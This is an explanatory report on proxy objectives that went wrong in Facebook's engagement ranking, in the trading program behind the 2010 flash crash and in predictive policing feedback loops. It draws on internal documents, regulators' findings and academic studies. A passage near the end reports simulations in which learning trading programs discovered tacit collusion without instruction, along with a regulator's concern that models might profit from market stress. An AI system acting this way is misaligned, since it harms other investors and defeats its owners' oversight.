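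In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was now going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals were struggling. Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own data scientists took his complaint seriously.

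One of them wrote a memo that November titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" The author found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments, and that the same pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and sites. The author predicted that some publishers would respond by profiting at their audience's expense. The author compared the feed to fast food, which sells well until people learn how it affects them, and concluded that the financial incentives Facebook was creating did not appear to be "aligned with our mission".

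Political parties began to adapt to the change. In a note of 1 April 2019, Facebook researchers reported what several European parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents produced the most engagement, and they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Some parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

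These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has turned nasty has reason to blame someone else for it. They also lack a comparison group, so they can't show how politics would have gone without MSI. Hagey and Horwitz cite a firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but that count began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which would have raised tempers anyway. Still, the parties' accounts agree with what the data scientists had found about publishers, and came from several countries with quite different politics.

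### How long the repair took

Facebook could correct its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric quickly when the problem was lost users. In April 2018, three months after launch, it found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used the Android app each day. Metz reports that by the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" that mixed MSI with recommended videos.

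Facebook took about three years to correct the weight it gave the "angry" reaction. In 2018 it cut the weight of every reaction from five likes to four. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing misinformation, toxic political content and false health claims. That April the company introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of them. By July a proposal was circulating to count several reactions as no more than a like, or as nothing, but its worldwide rollout was stopped at the last minute. Staff raised the idea again later that year, and one suggested removing the button altogether, but neither effort succeeded.

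In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half times that of a like, after research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. In September it set the weight of "angry" to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. Metz quotes a planning document from that July showing that the team had consulted the communications department on whether zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable".

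When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction from one and a half likes to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. That goes a little too far, because this last cut doesn't show how activity would have changed if Facebook had cut the weight from five likes in 2017. But a large drop was never likely, because people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, or about 147 likes for each angry reaction. The rarity of angry reactions and their clustering on the site's worst posts help to explain why overall engagement figures gave little sign of the problem.

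Reshares were harder to fix because they mattered more to engagement. Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had spread beyond the original poster's friends and followers. Colleagues later focused on a ranking component called downstream MSI, which ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, weakening this component for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in the spring of 2020.

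Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. By her account he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was now judging proposals to fix MSI by their effect on MSI. A change that stopped people from sharing and arguing over falsehoods would naturally lower the score, so a more effective change might look worse.

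The company also had safeguards of the kind LeCun expected, but one of them failed on the highest-scoring posts. When software judged a post to be harmful, Facebook could halve its ranking score. The average score was a few hundred, so this usually pushed the post far down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, so those posts stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," an employee wrote. Like the crash penalties in the driving rewards, the halving rule was weaker than it looked.

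### Facebook's defence

Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice president of global affairs, responded to the Wall Street Journal's series as a whole in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021). He rejected as "just plain false" the allegation that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes do more harm to other important goals than the problem they address, so a company that turns down some of its researchers' ideas may still be taking their work seriously. He added that it would be worrying if Facebook did no such research.

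Other representatives defended the ranking more directly. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook employed an integrity team to find and limit the damage. A spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The spokeswoman who spoke to Metz denied that MSI was a "sea change", because the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

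The record supports part of this. Facebook did study the problem, its staff wrote frankly about it, and it adopted several of their proposals. It had also changed how it treated reshares in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, before Zuckerberg declined to do so everywhere. But Clegg's point about trade-offs depends on what Facebook was weighing against these changes, which in Stepanov's account was engagement. Facebook left the weight of the "angry" reaction in place through at least two rounds of proposals, and the downside it had feared did not appear when it finally acted. A later section considers whether the company's profits or an honest mistake better explains its choices.

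### Did people get what they wanted?

A platform can answer that it gives people what they choose. Facebook's *You and the Algorithm* (2021) disputes the common view that users are powerless victims of manipulative systems, and its argument has some force in the case of YouTube. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks and began to favour those that people would watch for longer. Watch time is a better proxy than clicks because people who click on a misleading title are unlikely to keep watching for ten minutes, but it doesn't measure whether viewers are glad afterwards that they watched. Critics feared that YouTube's recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" towards political extremes, but later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, apparently because many of them were looking for such content.

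In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter to separate what people choose from what an algorithm adds. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the tweets in random order and asked the user about each one, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

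They measured differences in standard deviations, which reflect how much tweets in the chronological feed vary. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations), and the gap was larger among political tweets (0.75). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 for each), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17).

Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. The algorithm therefore succeeded at its objective while showing people political tweets they valued less. Users' choices of whom to follow cannot alone explain this gap, because the chronological feed already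 reflected those choices.

Milli and colleagues also reordered each user's tweets, about twenty per user, by whether the user had said they wanted to see more like them. The new top ten were less angry, less partisan and less hostile. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People's stated wishes are therefore also a proxy, and they leave out hostility toward the other side, which matters to a democracy. A larger pool of tweets might have given a better result, since the engagement algorithm had selected half of these.

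The audit covered the feeds at only one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. They answered questions about twenty tweets in a row, which is unlike normal scrolling. The audit also measured only how people felt right after reading a tweet, and those feelings may have faded within hours.

### Did feeds change political attitudes?

The largest search for lasting effects took place during the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Facebook's parent company, now called Meta. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, left others on the usual one, and followed both groups for up to three months.

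The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. Guess and colleagues found that people on Facebook saw less content that was uvcivil or contained slurs. On both platforms, people saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on affective polarisation (dislike of people who support the other party). Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess, covers two companion experiments, one that reduced content from like-minded sources and one that reduced reshared content. Neither changed political attitudes. The reshare result poses a problem for the case against MSI, because Facebook's own researchers had blamed reshares more than almost anything else.

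*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment that moved only the most hostile posts. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X (formerly Twitter), and 1,256 of them completed the study. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of the average feed.

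The experiment lasted ten days. After three days without any change, the extension pushed hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan dislike in the United States.

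Those intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small, though chance is a less likely explanation because the results of the two experiments moved in opposite directions. Feelings of anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling but not in the survey the day after the study, and nobody has shown how long the warmer feelings last. The engagement results are more useful for judging whether a better objective was available. Pushing the hostile posts down had no statistically significant effect on how often people visited, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and reshared posts. The study could have missed a small commercial cost, but it would probably have detected a large one.

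Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm X had built. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers asked American users which feed they had been using, then paid them to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, roughly three-quarters had started on the algorithmic feed and the rest on the chronological one. Because the study included both groups, the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and off separately.

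Turning the algorithmic feed on increased engagement and moved some opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans stressed, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Affective polarisation did not move in either direction.

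The accounts that people followed help to explain why turning the algorithm off had so little effect. X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Anyone who follows such an account still sees its posts after turning the algorithm off, so their feed does not return to what it was before. The people who had chosen a chronological feed before the study may also differ from everyone else in ways the researchers could not measure.

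This experiment is weaker evidence about engagement as an objective than about feeds in general. Posts in the algorithmic feed had received about five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which is consistent with ranking by engagement. But Gauthier and colleagues point out that the effects depend on the platform, the period and the preferences of its owner, Elon Musk. A shift towards one party's views could come from what users engage with, what the owner wants, or both. Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company, which suggests his preferences are not the whole explanation.

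### Why the results can all hold

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Milli and colleagues found that an algorithm selected angrier tweets and that people felt worse about the other side just after reading them. Neither finding implies that people's general attitudes will differ months later, which is when Guess and colleagues measured them. The Meta experiment also moved people off an algorithm they had used for years, and Gauthier and colleagues found no political effect from that kind of switch on X either.

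Facebook's chronological feed showed users less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy sources, and these changes may have had opposite effects. The reranking experiment removed hostile posts and left the rest of the feed largely alone, which may be why it changed users' feelings about the other party when switching to a chronological feed did not. Facebook had also cut the "angry" weight to zero in September 2020, so the default feed in the Meta study during the election was no longer the one that the Polish and Spanish parties had complained about.

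None of these experiments could measure the harm that those parties described, because each compared individuals within a single information environment. If a party makes its posts more negative because the formula rewards attacks, users on a chronological feed will see the attacks too, and so will people who read about them in a newspaper. Comparing the two groups of users misses that part of the effect. Milli and colleagues make this point about both their own audit and the Meta study. Measuring it would require changing the formula for some whole countries and not others. The closest public evidence is Facebook's internal notes from 2019.

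Studies that paid people to leave Facebook provide some indirect evidence. According to Gauthier and colleagues, deactivating accounts in 2018, the year MSI began, reduced political polarisation. But deactivation removes friends, groups and advertisements along with the ranking, so the effect of the formula can't be isolated. The fairest reading is that engagement ranking promotes hostile political content that people say they would rather not see, that this content can shift feelings slightly in the short run, and that the effect on political life as a whole is unknown. The evidence does not establish that MSI polarised whole countries, but the Meta experiments do not rule that out.

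### How the case answers the questions

Facebook was a competent developer by any measure other than the outcome. It had nearly three billion users, revenue of $86 billion in 2020 and enough data scientists to diagnose its own feed in detail. The software worked as its makers intended, promoting posts that drew comments and reactions. The trouble was that the objective ignored whether an interaction was friendly or hostile, and how publishers and political parties would respond once they understood the formula. An employee had raised the problem of hostile interactions in general terms early on, and by November 2018 Facebook had an internal analysis of both problems.

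A crude formula may have been a reasonable start in late 2017, when Facebook's staff had a month to choose the weights. There was no perfect alternative, and there still isn't. Surveys of what users value are scarce compared with clicks, and users' stated preferences have the partisan bias that Milli and colleagues found. But Facebook could have made the formula less harmful at any time by lowering some of the weights. An employee noted in 2019 that changing the reaction weights would be an easy fix compared with teaching software to recognise toxic comments.

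The specification claim and the testing claim both fail here. A capable company deployed an objective with an important omission, and three tests and a survey of 69,000 people did not stop it. The evidence for the correction claim is stronger. Employees found the faults themselves, and Facebook removed the "angry" weight a year before the public saw Haugen's documents, so no leak or lawsuit forced that change. The fix still took about three years, compared with five months for the loss of users in India. Facebook made a partial change to its handling of reshares in 2020. It did not begin to reduce the role of predicted comments and shares in ranking political posts more broadly until August 2021, after user surveys and public criticism over the attack on the US Capitol that January.

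## What happened when trading programs were given narrow instructions?

Financial markets offer a different kind of evidence from social media because trading programs act in fractions of a second, their mistakes cost money at once, and exchanges record what they do. Investigators can therefore reconstruct events almost to the millisecond. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes, with no news to explain it, and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators traced the start of this "flash crash" to one program with a very narrow instruction.

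### Two sales of the same size

That afternoon a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a falling market. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a seller makes money when shares fall. Regulators did not name the company, but officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that it was Waddell & Reed, of Kansas.

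Selling that many contracts at once would drive the price down, so firms use programs to split such orders into small pieces. This program was set to sell at 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to a joint report by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

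In a calm market, trading volume is a decent proxy for the presence of willing buyers. Heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy, and a seller who accounts for a small share of it should barely move the price. Within the previous year, however, the same company had made another sale at least as large by combining manual trading with several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes for all 75,000 on 6 May.

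### How selling produced more selling

If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program following a 9% rule sells 1,800 in the next. If volume then rises to 100,000, the program sells 9,000, whether the new trades came from eager buyers or from people trying to exit their positions.

| Minute | Contracts traded by everyone | Program's target (9% of the previous minute) | Target as a share of this minute's trading |
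|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | | |
| 2 | 50,000 | 1,800 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 4,500 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 9% |

These numbers are invented, but 100,000 a minute is close to the volume at the height of the crash. The danger is that the program's own sales can raise the volume it responds to. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands *n* times within a minute, counting the first sale. For every contract sold in one minute, the program then sells another 0.09 × *n* in the next. If *n* is 5, that is 0.45 of a contract, and the effect dies away. If *n* is 12, it is 1.08, and the program's selling grows even with no new buyers.

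High-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell very rapidly, bought many of the first contracts the program sold. They make their money by trading often and holding little, so they soon sold again. In the last 14 seconds before the low, by the regulators' count, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, called this "hot potato volume". He pointed out, in remarks reported in Euromoney's *Securities trading*, that the market could absorb the large order only if there were buyers willing to hold the contracts for more than a few seconds.

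Such buyers were already scarce. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled markets all day, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the value of orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The program started at 2:32. Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44 the E-mini lost about 3%, and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. By that point the waiting buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

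### Five seconds, and what the safeguards did

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had installed it to stop chains of automatic sell orders from pushing a price too far. During the halt, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb, and by 2:55 it had returned to its pre-crash level.

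Most accounts credit the halt with ending the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, raised another possibility. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the same index had been arriving later and later, so some traders may have been looking at stale prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports were labelled as delayed, and the recovery followed immediately. Aldrich and his colleagues left open whether the labelling helped cause the recovery and whether the halt was necessary for it.

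The trouble then spread to individual shares, partly because of safeguards like LeCun's brakes. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved beyond set limits, so that staff could check for bad data or some disaster they had not heard about. This was prudent for each firm and worked as intended, but when many of them stopped together, some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", absurdly low placeholder bids that were never meant to result in a trade. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes, and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

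Over 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel them all. Five weeks after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The market already had circuit breakers for much larger market-wide falls, but the crash had not triggered them. The new rules first covered shares in the S&P 500 and were extended to many more in September. A later version, described in Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility*, kept trades within a price band, which prevented the most extreme trades.

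### The argument over the cause

Within days, the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected to the regulators' account, calling the fund's order legitimate and consistent with normal practice. It said that more than half of the fund's selling took place while prices were rising, and that the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline.

Both figures are compatible with the regulators' account. According to their report, the program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the rest afterwards. A 9% rule can also produce a share below 5% when volume is rising fast, because the rule is based on the previous minute's volume, as the third row of the table shows. More importantly, CME Group relied on trading volume, the same flawed proxy the program used. A share of volume is a poor measure of pressure on the price when so much of the volume comes from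 traders reselling the same contracts to each other.

A better measure is the net buying and selling by longer-term investors. According to the regulators, between 2:32 and 2:45 longer-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000. The gap of about 30,000 is slightly smaller than the number the program sold, so without the program there would have been no gap if everyone else had acted the same. Other traders would not have acted exactly the same, so this does not prove that the program caused the crash, but it makes it hard to argue that the order played no part.

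Waddell & Reed gave its trading records to Nanex, a market data firm, in the hope of clearing its name, and Nanex blamed the firms that resold the contracts. aiCIO, a magazine for institutional investors, quotes Nanex's verdict that the program was "very well behaved" and stopped when prices fell sharply. The magazine also reports that the program would not sell below a set price. Flood reported in a follow-up, *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade*, that the program belonged to the fund's broker, Barclays Capital, and that people close to the trade said it had handled much larger orders without trouble. A CFTC spokesman replied that the regulators had interviewed the fund and the broker and were confident of their description.

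The economist Albert Menkveld later studied records supplied by the fund. In a passage reproduced in Themis Trading's *Who Really Did Cause The Flash Crash?* (2013), he concluded that the seller had a volume target but "did not follow it blindly", and timed some trades to catch brief price rises. He found that the seller's trades did not directly cause the steep drops, but that other traders sold heavily about 300 milliseconds after those trades. He attributed the crash to the interaction between traders.

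So "without regard to price" was probably too strong as a description of each order, though it fits the overall pace better, since nobody disputes that the sale took twenty minutes. Menkveld and his colleague Bart Zhou Yueshen found that traders who normally buy in one market and sell in another had stopped keeping prices in line, which left the fund dependent on buyers of E-minis alone. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen gives their estimate of the fund's excess cost as between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2–6% of the value of the sale. The program therefore harmed the fund as well as disrupting the market for everyone else. Kyle and Obizhaeva, who compared several historical crashes with a model of how large sales move prices, also suggest that selling too fast may have deepened the 2010 fall.

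In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini transaction by more than 15,000 accounts over four days. Of the accounts that kept their holdings low, they classified the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. As prices fell on 6 May, the relationship between these traders' holdings and price changes was much the same as on the three days before. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000. Several of the researchers had worked for the CFTC, and an early version of their study fed into the official report, so the two are not independent. But if they are right, the fast programs also did what their owners had designed them to do, and keeping holdings small did harm only when the rest of the market needed someone to hold more.

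In 2015, American prosecutors charged another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) states that his fake sell orders made up 20–29% of all waiting sell orders on the day of the crash, and that he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance. A judge gave him a year's home detention instead of prison because he had helped the authorities, according to Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

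Sarao's part in the crash is doubtful. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues examined records of both waiting orders and completed trades. They found almost no link between order imbalances as far from the current price as his and later price movements. They judged it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash, and found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. They also warned that nobody outside the firms could inspect the other programs active that day, which is probably why the dispute has not fully ended.

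### Knight Capital and Citigroup

Neither of two later accidents often described alongside the flash crash was caused by the program's objective. One began on 1 August 2012, when the American broker Knight Capital started using new software to route customers' orders. Staff had installed it incorrectly, and it set off an old, defective function that Knight had left in the system. That function did not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. The SEC later found that the system had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and that Knight had lost over $460 million. This was a bug, since nobody at Knight wanted those trades.

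The Knight case bears on the belief that competent people install safeguards, because the firm lacked a safeguard that the law required and that its own survival depended on. After 2010, a federal rule required brokers to have controls against mistaken and duplicate orders. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note, lists what was missing. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The account that filled up with unwanted shares had a limit, but no automatic block enforced it. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

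On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistyped the order and created one for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, but the rest went to a program that sold about $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled it. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million in 2024. They found that it had no hard block to reject the whole order, and that the trader could dismiss a pop-up of warnings without reading them all. Unlike Waddell & Reed's program, Citigroup's was given the wrong number, but both programs could carry out an instruction much faster than anyone could judge whether it still made sense.

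### When programs find their own strategy

Waddell & Reed's program followed a rule that a person had written. Newer systems can learn their own rules from a broad goal such as profit, which makes omissions harder to spot. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several trading programs had useful information about an asset's value and each learned by trial and error to increase its own profit. The programs learned to trade less aggressively on their information than they would under competition, which would have moved the price towards the true value and left little profit for any of them. As a result, they all earned more than competition would allow, although they had no agreement, no means of communication and no instruction to collude.

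The programs learned to trade less aggressively in two ways. In some markets, they learned that if one of them traded too aggressively, the others would do the same and the extra profit would vanish, so holding back was more profitable. In noisier markets, a flaw in how they learned led to a similar result. A program that tried a bold trade and lost through bad luck tended to drop that strategy for good, so it never tried it enough to learn that it usually worked. The second route is harder for regulators because there is no threat or retaliation to look for.

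The goal of profit fully describes what each program's owner wants, but it leaves out the competition that other investors rely on. These are simulations with simple learning programs, so they show that such collusion is possible but give little evidence of how common it is in real markets. In *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025) raised a related concern that trading models might learn that they can profit from market stress, and then act in ways that make stress more likely. There is no known example of this happening.

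### Why the correction was quick

Waddell & Reed and its broker were competent by any ordinary standard. CME Group put the fund's portfolio at $75 billion, and the people who ran the program had reportedly used it for larger orders. If so, their experience was a poor test of the rule, which worked well until a day when high trading volume did not mean there were enough willing buyers. A better instruction was available, since the fund had already sold as many contracts with programs that factored in price and time. This makes the case a clearer specification failure than Facebook's. The dispute over how far the program factored in price weakens the case somewhat but does not remove it.

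This case supports the correction claim much better. A safeguard halted the fall within seconds, the exchanges cancelled the worst trades that evening, and new rules arrived in five weeks. Several things made this possible. The damage showed up immediately in prices, and one cent for a share in Accenture was obviously wrong. All E-mini trading took place on a single exchange, which could stop it without anyone's consent. Exchanges could reverse trades because there were records of who owed what to whom. The exchanges, which proposed the circuit breakers themselves, also had good reason to help, because investors who do not trust prices take their business elsewhere.

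These repairs limited the harm that a badly instructed program could do, but firms still decided what instructions to give their programs. Sudden price swings that quickly reverse have continued, including a jump in the price of American government bonds in October 2014. The exchanges had also cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor whose shares had sold at half their value got nothing back.

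## What did predictive policing systems predict?

Predictive policing software uses police records to estimate where crime will happen next, or who will be involved in it, and the police act on the results. The records are partial because they include only the offences that people report and the ones that officers find, and what officers find depends on where they go. With the trading programs, by contrast, the damage showed in prices within minutes, and exchanges had a record of every trade.

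*Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, dates the idea that an algorithm could predict crime hot spots to around 2009. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, a research arm of the US Justice Department, paid seven agencies to develop models, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

### Maps of places and lists of people

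The best-known system for predicting where crime would happen was PredPol, which a company of the same name sold to police departments. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Two of its co-founders, the academics George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, published the algorithm so that others could examine it. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how the software divides a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block. Each morning it ranks the boxes by predicted crime and marks the top 20 on a map, and officers patrol them when they have time.

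The prediction for each box depends only on the crimes that police have already recorded there:

predicted crimes per day = μ + the sum of θω e^(−ωt) over all past crimes in the box

Here μ is the box's usual daily rate and t is the number of days since each past crime. The rest of the formula comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how fast that effect fades. Suppose a box usually has about seven recorded burglaries a year, or 0.02 a day, and that θ is 0.1 and ω is 0.2. A new burglary adds 0.02 to the daily prediction, doubling it, and this addition halves every three and a half days.

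Chicago's police used a list of people, the Strategic Subject List, which they introduced in March 2013 with 426 names. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built the model behind it from arrest records. For each person, the model counted how many people arrested alongside them had later been killed, and how many had been arrested with someone who was later killed. It used these two counts to estimate the person's own risk of being killed.

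Both systems therefore relied on proxies. PredPol's developers fitted it to recorded crime, which leaves out offences that nobody reports or discovers. Chicago's list relied on arrests, which also depend on whom officers choose to stop. Even a perfect forecast of crime would not measure public safety, which also depends on how serious the crimes are, whether a patrol prevents them and how much the patrol burdens residents.

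Preventing crime can make predictions look less accurate. If a patrol car scares off a burglar, the prediction for that box looks wrong. In one Los Angeles division, 4.7% of crimes fell inside the algorithm's boxes on days when officers did not have its map, and 3.9% on days when they did. Mohler and colleagues expected a decrease, but the numbers are too small to be sure of the cause.

### How patrols can feed the records

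Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 11 offences in Northside and 10 in Southside. The software sends each day's patrol to the district with more records. Officers find 10 offences a day in whichever district they patrol, and nobody records crime where there is no patrol.

| After day | Northside records | Southside records | Northside's share |
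|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 10 | 111 | 10 | 92% |
| 30 | 311 | 10 | 97% |

The patrols and the records form a feedback loop. A police chief who compared the predictions with the records would find that the predictions had been right every day, and could discover the mistake only by sending someone to Southside.

Real departments do not send every patrol to one place, so *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed a milder rule. Its model is an urn with one ball for each recorded crime, red for one district and black for the other. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to go, then put it back, so a district with 60% of the records has a 60% chance of getting that day's patrol. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

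If the two districts have equal crime, the share of patrols settles at a value that depends on the starting records and luck. Starting from 11 and 10, Northside's share would usually end up between 30% and 75%, and further patrols would never bring it back to half. The result is more extreme if the rates differ at all. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, a proportionate split would give the second district 52% of patrols, but Ensign and colleagues proved that the model eventually gives it all of them.

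Reports from the public weaken the loop, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the district with the 11% rate 53.6% of patrols instead of 52.4%, a trivial error. With rates of 10% and 30%, the busier district gets 82% instead of 75%. The practical danger depends heavily on the type of crime, because victims usually report a stolen car, but police learn about most drug possession by looking for it.

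Ensign and colleagues also proposed filtering the data that goes into the prediction software, without changing the software itself. If police spend 90% of days in one district and 10% in the other, the filter discards 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second. With equal crime, both districts then contribute the same number of records. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this brought patrols close to the true crime rates, though with considerable noise.

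The correction assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if they don't. It also needs some patrols in every district. In the Northside example, where all patrols go to one place, the filter would discard every new record and the police would still learn nothing about Southside.

### The Oakland simulation

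Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey let them estimate drug use without police data. The survey, combined with census data, suggested that people used drugs at similar rates across the city. But police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in some largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

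Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have sent police mostly to neighbourhoods already overrepresented in the records, and would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. They then assumed that officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted places and elsewhere grew steadily. They concluded that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

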